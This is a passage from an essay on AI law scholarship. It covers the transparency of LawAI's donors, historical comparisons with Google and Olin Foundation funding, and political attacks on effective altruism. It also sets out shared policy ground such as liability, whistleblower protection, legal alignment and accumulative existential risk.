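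Donors' investments could more easily affect which remedies scholars compare. For instance, a scholar might study whether a company should report accidents involving its AI system but never ask whether a private company should own such a system at all. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to compare the range of remedies considered in funded and unfunded work, including work by scholars who have no wish to preserve the existing companies.

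### LawAI's statements on independence

LawAI describes itself as non-partisan and writes that "we take our independence seriously". In its annual report, it asks for donations so that it can remain "independent of commercial or political influences". It also claims independence on its donation page.

These are statements of intention. LawAI does not name its donors or set out a rule on gifts in any of the three places, so a reader can't learn from them whether it would accept money from an AI company or a large shareholder in one, or whether a donor may see a paper before publication. LawAI also advises companies as well as governments, and its director of research used to work at OpenAI, but it does not explain there how it handles a conflict between clients. Three of its founders sit on its board, so it is unclear who outside the organisation could enforce a rule on gifts or conflicts.

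American law doesn't require LawAI to tell the public more. Charities report their largest donors to the tax authorities, which keep the names confidential. California once made charities give the same names to its attorney general, but the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). The Court reasoned that people may be afraid to support a cause if the state keeps a list of its donors. That fear is reasonable when senior officials are attacking effective altruism.

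LawAI could reduce the problem without exposing small donors by naming anyone who gives more than a certain amount, publishing its conflict-of-interest policy and listing the companies it advises. Without this information, outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss the critics' suspicions. Disclosure would let a legislator see when a donor stands to gain from a recommendation, though it would not prove that the research is sound.

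### Google's money and the Olin Foundation

Technology-law scholars have funding problems of their own. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, counted 329 papers on policy questions of interest to Google by authors with some financial connection to the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid between $5,000 and $400,000 for academic work, and that some authors had shared drafts with the company before publication. Several scholars disputed their inclusion on the watchdog's list, and the watchdog had received money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.

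Google had a direct financial interest in the results, since a paper against stricter antitrust enforcement could help it in an actual case. A longtermist donor with no shares in an AI company may be mistaken, or may overrate one danger, but doesn't become richer when a scholar agrees. This defence of longtermist funding is considerably weaker for donors who own shares in Anthropic.

The John M. Olin Foundation is a closer comparison, because it wanted to change how lawyers think. Before it closed in 2005, it gave about $68 million to law and economics, which uses economics to study legal rules. That is more than ten times the known longtermist grants for legal research on AI, even before allowing for inflation. James Piereson, who ran the foundation, later explained that a law school dean would have refused money for openly conservative legal teaching but would accept a programme with real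 academic content. He expected economic analysis to tend to make lawyers more sympathetic to free markets.

Olin seems to have had little need to dictate conclusions. It paid for centres at leading universities, including Harvard, Yale and Chicago, and some of the professors who benefited were political liberals. The funding has ended, but cost-benefit reasoning of the kind Posner applied to catastrophes is now ordinary in American law schools, and scholars judge it by its arguments without asking who paid for it forty years ago.

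The best evidence of the effect on law comes from a related programme. From 1976 the law professor Henry Manne ran economics courses for federal judges, with money from companies and conservative foundations. The courses lasted about two weeks, and nearly half of all federal judges attended. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the course. They found that judges who had attended used more economic language, gave more conservative rulings in economic cases and decided against regulatory agencies more often.

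Manne's courses show that donors can affect the law through training, without anyone telling a judge how to decide a case. LawAI's fellowships and its briefings for officials could have a similar effect in the opposite direction, making regulators more willing to act on catastrophic risk. Whether that would be harmful depends on whether the lessons are right, and knowing who funded them doesn't settle that. Most of the Olin centres, however, carried the foundation's name, so readers knew who had paid for them.

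### The Trump administration's attacks

In 2026 American officials attacked effective altruism for very different reasons. In late February, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would continue to dominate AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

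Forlini reported that the administration wanted to prevent AI regulation because it feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. Attacking effective altruists was a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to laws. The movement was a convenient target because 70% of the respondents to its 2024 survey leaned left and many were young, white, male and highly educated.

Some of this resembles the academic criticism, because both describe a small, wealthy movement with too much influence. But critical legal scholars usually want stronger public control over AI companies, and they object that longtermist donors direct attention away from it. The officials want less regulation and object that effective altruists are asking for more. Unlike a slogan, Bliss and Crary's criticism also comes with evidence and arguments that other scholars can test.

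The attacks should therefore not count for or against the academic case. An official's hostility to LawAI's donors doesn't show that their influence is harmful, and a scholar who asks LawAI to name them is not helping the Pentagon. But the attacks may make frank criticism harder if researchers in the field start treating every question about money as an attempt to shut them down.

The critiques have not obviously persuaded the public. Forlini cited a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Many of the people Bliss interviewed had wanted to keep discussion of existential risk among experts so that it would not become partisan. Government officials have since made it partisan, and lawyers in the field did little to organise the many people who are now worried about it.

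## Where critics and catastrophic-risk scholars agree

Judges who disagree about morality and politics still have to decide cases together. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) described how they do this by agreeing on a result and a modest reason for it, while leaving the deeper question open. He called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, people who want to protect endangered species may feel a duty to nature, worry about ecological stability or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all support the same statute without settling which reason is right.

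Sunstein also described a looser kind of agreement, in which people share a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They may all favour racial equality, for instance, but be divided over affirmative action. Agreement that AI should be "responsible" is of this kind and settles very little. Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who can't agree on an abstraction often do better to discuss something more particular. In AI law, that would be a specific duty, such as publishing a safety plan.

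Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas, now at LawAI, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought people often exaggerated the differences between researchers concerned with existing problems, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with more advanced AI. They feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups.

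Their evidence was two historical cases. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 may have weakened that field's influence on policy. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. But they also had good contacts in Washington and among Soviet scientists, so the comparison can't show that unity explains their influence.

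Stix and Maas suggested agreements on military AI, AI-generated disinformation, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and tools for steering what people see and believe. Someone worried about present harms may want to restrict these steering tools because companies use them to manipulate customers, while someone worried about the far future may fear that a government will use them to preserve its own values forever.

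They also warned that such an agreement may break down unexpectedly, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. If the wording is too vague, the groups will postpone their argument without gaining a usable rule.

### Shared policies

The clearest area of agreement is transparency. Arbel, Tokson and Lin proposed public registers of AI developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise the AI safety community, also support transparency requirements.

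Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a similar overlap among AI researchers. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Both sets dealt with transparency, but the ethics papers focused more on explaining automated decisions, and the safety papers on looking inside models to monitor and control them. A law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities to a regulator might therefore satisfy many safety researchers without helping someone who wants to know why a bank's software refused them a loan.

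Critics and catastrophic-risk scholars also both support liability. Sunstein used strict liability as an example of a rule that people support for different reasons. Some think it is efficient, some think it distributes losses fairly, and others see it as a matter of basic rights. In AI law, Weil values liability as a deterrent, Kaminski as a remedy for injured people, and Dickinson as an alternative to new technology statutes.

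All three would let people sue over injuries from AI, but they disagree about what a plaintiff must prove and how much a company should pay. Weil proposes strict liability and punitive damages, which go well beyond the negligence law Dickinson prefers.

LawAI staff members Bullock and Arnold support whistleblower protections. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), they gave their own views, not LawAI's, and called such protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions" that help governments learn about risks. The issue had become prominent in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts that those who refused would lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

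California's general whistleblower statute doesn't cover an AI engineer who discovers a grave danger but no violation of the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommended closing that gap. It also warned that companies can defeat a whistleblower statute with broad nondisclosure agreements unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable. SB 53 now protects some AI employees and requires certain companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

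A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect whistleblowers who are contractors as well as those who are employees. They would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. One remaining weakness, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, is that the federal proposals help only after somebody has spoken up.

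Outside the catastrophic-risk field, Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) also called for strong protections in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*. They were research assistants at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI policy based on human rights and democracy. An article in the National Law Review supported whistleblower legislation by citing a warning about extinction and warnings about biased algorithms that deny people health care. One law can address both concerns because it can protect employees whichever danger they report. These articles show agreement between people with different fears, but not that critics such as Calo or Crary trust longtermist donors any more than before.

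LawAI and many campaigners against present harms also both opposed the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws. The 36 state attorneys general who wrote to Congress against a moratorium were defending their own states' powers, so their letter is little evidence of what academic critics think. LawAI's affiliates are divided on the question.

### How often researchers engage with the other side

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom discuss each other's work in depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model score each paper on how directly it dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, then checked the unusual cases by hand. About 95.4% of the papers scored low on both measures, and only 59 scored high on both. Another 32 confronted the other field without trying to combine the two fields' concerns, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely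 as safety papers to do this.

The 95.4% figure doesn't mean most researchers are hostile to the other field. A paper on making image-recognition software more reliable has little reason to discuss discrimination or extinction, and about a fifth of the papers in this group dealt with robustness or resistance to attack. The scoring was also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own scores matched the model's only modestly at first, and the match improved after they read its explanations and revised some of their judgements. They also didn't study legal scholarship separately, where the two sides may have more contact.

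### Legal alignment

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 17 legal scholars and others, led by Kolt and Caputo, tried to combine the two fields' concerns. They proposed designing AI systems to follow law as well as the rules companies write for their own models. Their main reason was legitimacy. In a democracy, legislatures and courts make law in public and citizens can challenge it, whereas companies often choose a model's principles with little public involvement.

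They described three ways to use law. The simplest is to treat legal rules as limits on what a system may do. An AI agent building a website, for instance, would check whether it had permission to copy a photograph, even if copyright law applied only to people.

A system could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation. Suppose a developer has told it to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous social media account from public information. The instruction doesn't clearly cover this request, so the system could compare the request with earlier cases and consider the instruction's purpose, as a judge might with an ambiguous statute.

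The third way is to adapt legal relationships. Agency law governs people, such as employees, who act on behalf of others. An AI assistant handling someone's money could follow similar duties by staying within the authority the user gave it, avoiding conflicts of interest and asking when unsure.

The proposal could reduce both kinds of harm. A system that refused to break into computers would be less likely to cause a catastrophe, and one that obeyed anti-discrimination law would be less likely to reject job applicants unfairly. To check whether systems behave this way, Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors suggested that governments could require tests before and after release. They also suggested giving outside researchers access to developers' instructions and creating a way to report cases in which AI breaks the law.

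They called legal compliance a "lower bound", because the law does not address many questions and a lawful system can still do harm. Some laws are also unjust. They wrote that a well-designed system would not obey laws supporting genocide or slavery, but left harder cases open, such as a tax law that hurts a minority with little political power. Many legal rules also depend on a person's intention, which has no obvious equivalent in software. They argued that developers should not escape liability merely by designing a system to follow the law.

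The group ranges from O'Keefe of LawAI to Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard scholar of internet law. It also includes the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Iason Gabriel and Seth Lazar, who are better known for work on the ethics of AI and the power of those who control it.

Their collaboration is weak evidence of wider agreement. People choose their co-authors, so a joint paper mainly shows that some members of each group were willing to work together. Kasirzadeh has argued for such cooperation elsewhere, while Calo, Wu, Kaminski and Crary are not among the authors. The paper also avoids taking sides between competing theories of law, and a research agenda doesn't require choosing between two uses of the same public money. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the work, so critics who distrust those funders may not regard it as neutral.

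### AlgorithmWatch's position

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, September 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates harms such as discrimination and election misinformation. The organization takes long-term risks seriously and agrees that people in the future matter morally. But it rejects artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, as the sole focus of policy. It prefers methods such as assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights with input from a wide range of people.

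Loi and colleagues objected mainly to calculations in which even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations can outweigh violations of living people's rights. They concluded that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such calculations dominate.

That conclusion is too sweeping for the legal work, most of which doesn't depend on longtermism. For example, AlgorithmWatch could debate Weil's proposal for punitive damages without deciding how much future generations matter.

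Loi and colleagues also thought longtermists might overlook disasters with slow political causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make cooperation harder and leave societies unable to deal with an existential threat. They considered this about as plausible as a collapse caused by AI with the wrong goals, but gave no probability for either. They acknowledged that their suspicion of bias needed more research.

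### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024) had already developed a similar idea in detail in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguished "decisive" risks, in which an extremely capable AI suddenly causes a disaster, from "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made people doubt what they see and hear, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off power across three continents, and financial markets crash. Governments can't organise a joint response because they are struggling with unrest at home, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems, but each makes it harder to recover from the others.

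For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh suggested central controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wanted a network of regulators to monitor particular sectors and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. If she is right, a law against manipulative chatbots could also help prevent a catastrophe, and the two sides would have less to disagree about.

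Existential-risk researchers have long allowed for slow disasters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers how people might lose influence as AI takes over more of society's work. It cites Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks, which included the slow erosion of humanity's core values.

A sceptic could answer that Kasirzadeh has just given ordinary harms a more alarming name. She considered a related objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replied that countries now depend on each other so closely that a local failure can spread around the world, as Covid did. The world recovered from Covid, however, so the example shows that a shock can spread widely but doesn't show that the damage will be permanent.

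In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argued that Kasirzadeh considered only feedback that makes the danger worse. People may also notice what is happening, organise against it and change course. Jedlička made the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Resistance may fail, but a forecast that leaves it out will make collapse look more likely than it is.

To answer the charge of relabelling, researchers would need to show how particular harms combine. Unfair rejections by hiring software harm applicants, but even a million of them would threaten civilisation only if they also damaged something society needs in an emergency, such as trust in public institutions. Kasirzadeh accepted that not every social harm has existential implications. She called for computer simulations and for thresholds that would warn of an approaching collapse. Without them, a regulator can't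 distinguish a dangerous build-up of harms from many separate problems.

A harm can build up and deserve attention without leading to extinction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" for harms that develop through repeated everyday use of AI, and treats them separately from existential risk. Keeping the two separate may be safer for victims. A job applicant unlawfully rejected by software deserves a remedy whether or not the rejection makes catastrophe more likely, but might not get one if regulators cared about discrimination only as a step towards catastrophe.

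### Where agreement stops

Two groups can support the same reporting law and still disagree about what the regulator should do with the reports. Suppose an agency with ten investigators receives one report of a model helping to design a virus and 500 reports of software wrongly refusing people benefits. Agreement on reporting alone doesn't settle which to investigate first. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces such disputes partly to different ideas of the problem, since safety researchers want to control AI while ethics researchers want it to be just.

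Licensing also causes disagreement within each side. Wu and Kaminski disagree about it, as do Weil, who would rely mainly on liability, and Arbel, Tokson and Lin, who would require permits. The legal alignment group suggested only that certain systems in high-risk fields could need certification. People can support whistleblower protection without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because it imposes a relatively small burden. A licensing requirement can keep a company out of the market, so supporters have to show that the danger justifies it.

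Open release, where a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and alter, is also hard to settle by compromise. Wu wants publicly funded open models, while Arbel, Tokson and Lin warn that users can cheaply remove safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar difference among researchers, with ethics papers discussing open models mainly in terms of liability and accountability, and safety papers in terms of misuse. A government could restrict the release of only the strongest models, but the two sides would still have to agree on a threshold. A mistaken release would be hard to correct because developers can't recall downloaded copies.

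Distrust of the funders would remain even if the two sides agreed on every rule. Loi and colleagues pointed out that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not that it changed any of the senator's decisions. Sunstein's kind of agreement works because people don't have to examine each other's deeper reasons. Critics who suspect a donor's motives want to examine those reasons, so they may support LawAI's proposals on whistleblowers and still ask who paid for them.
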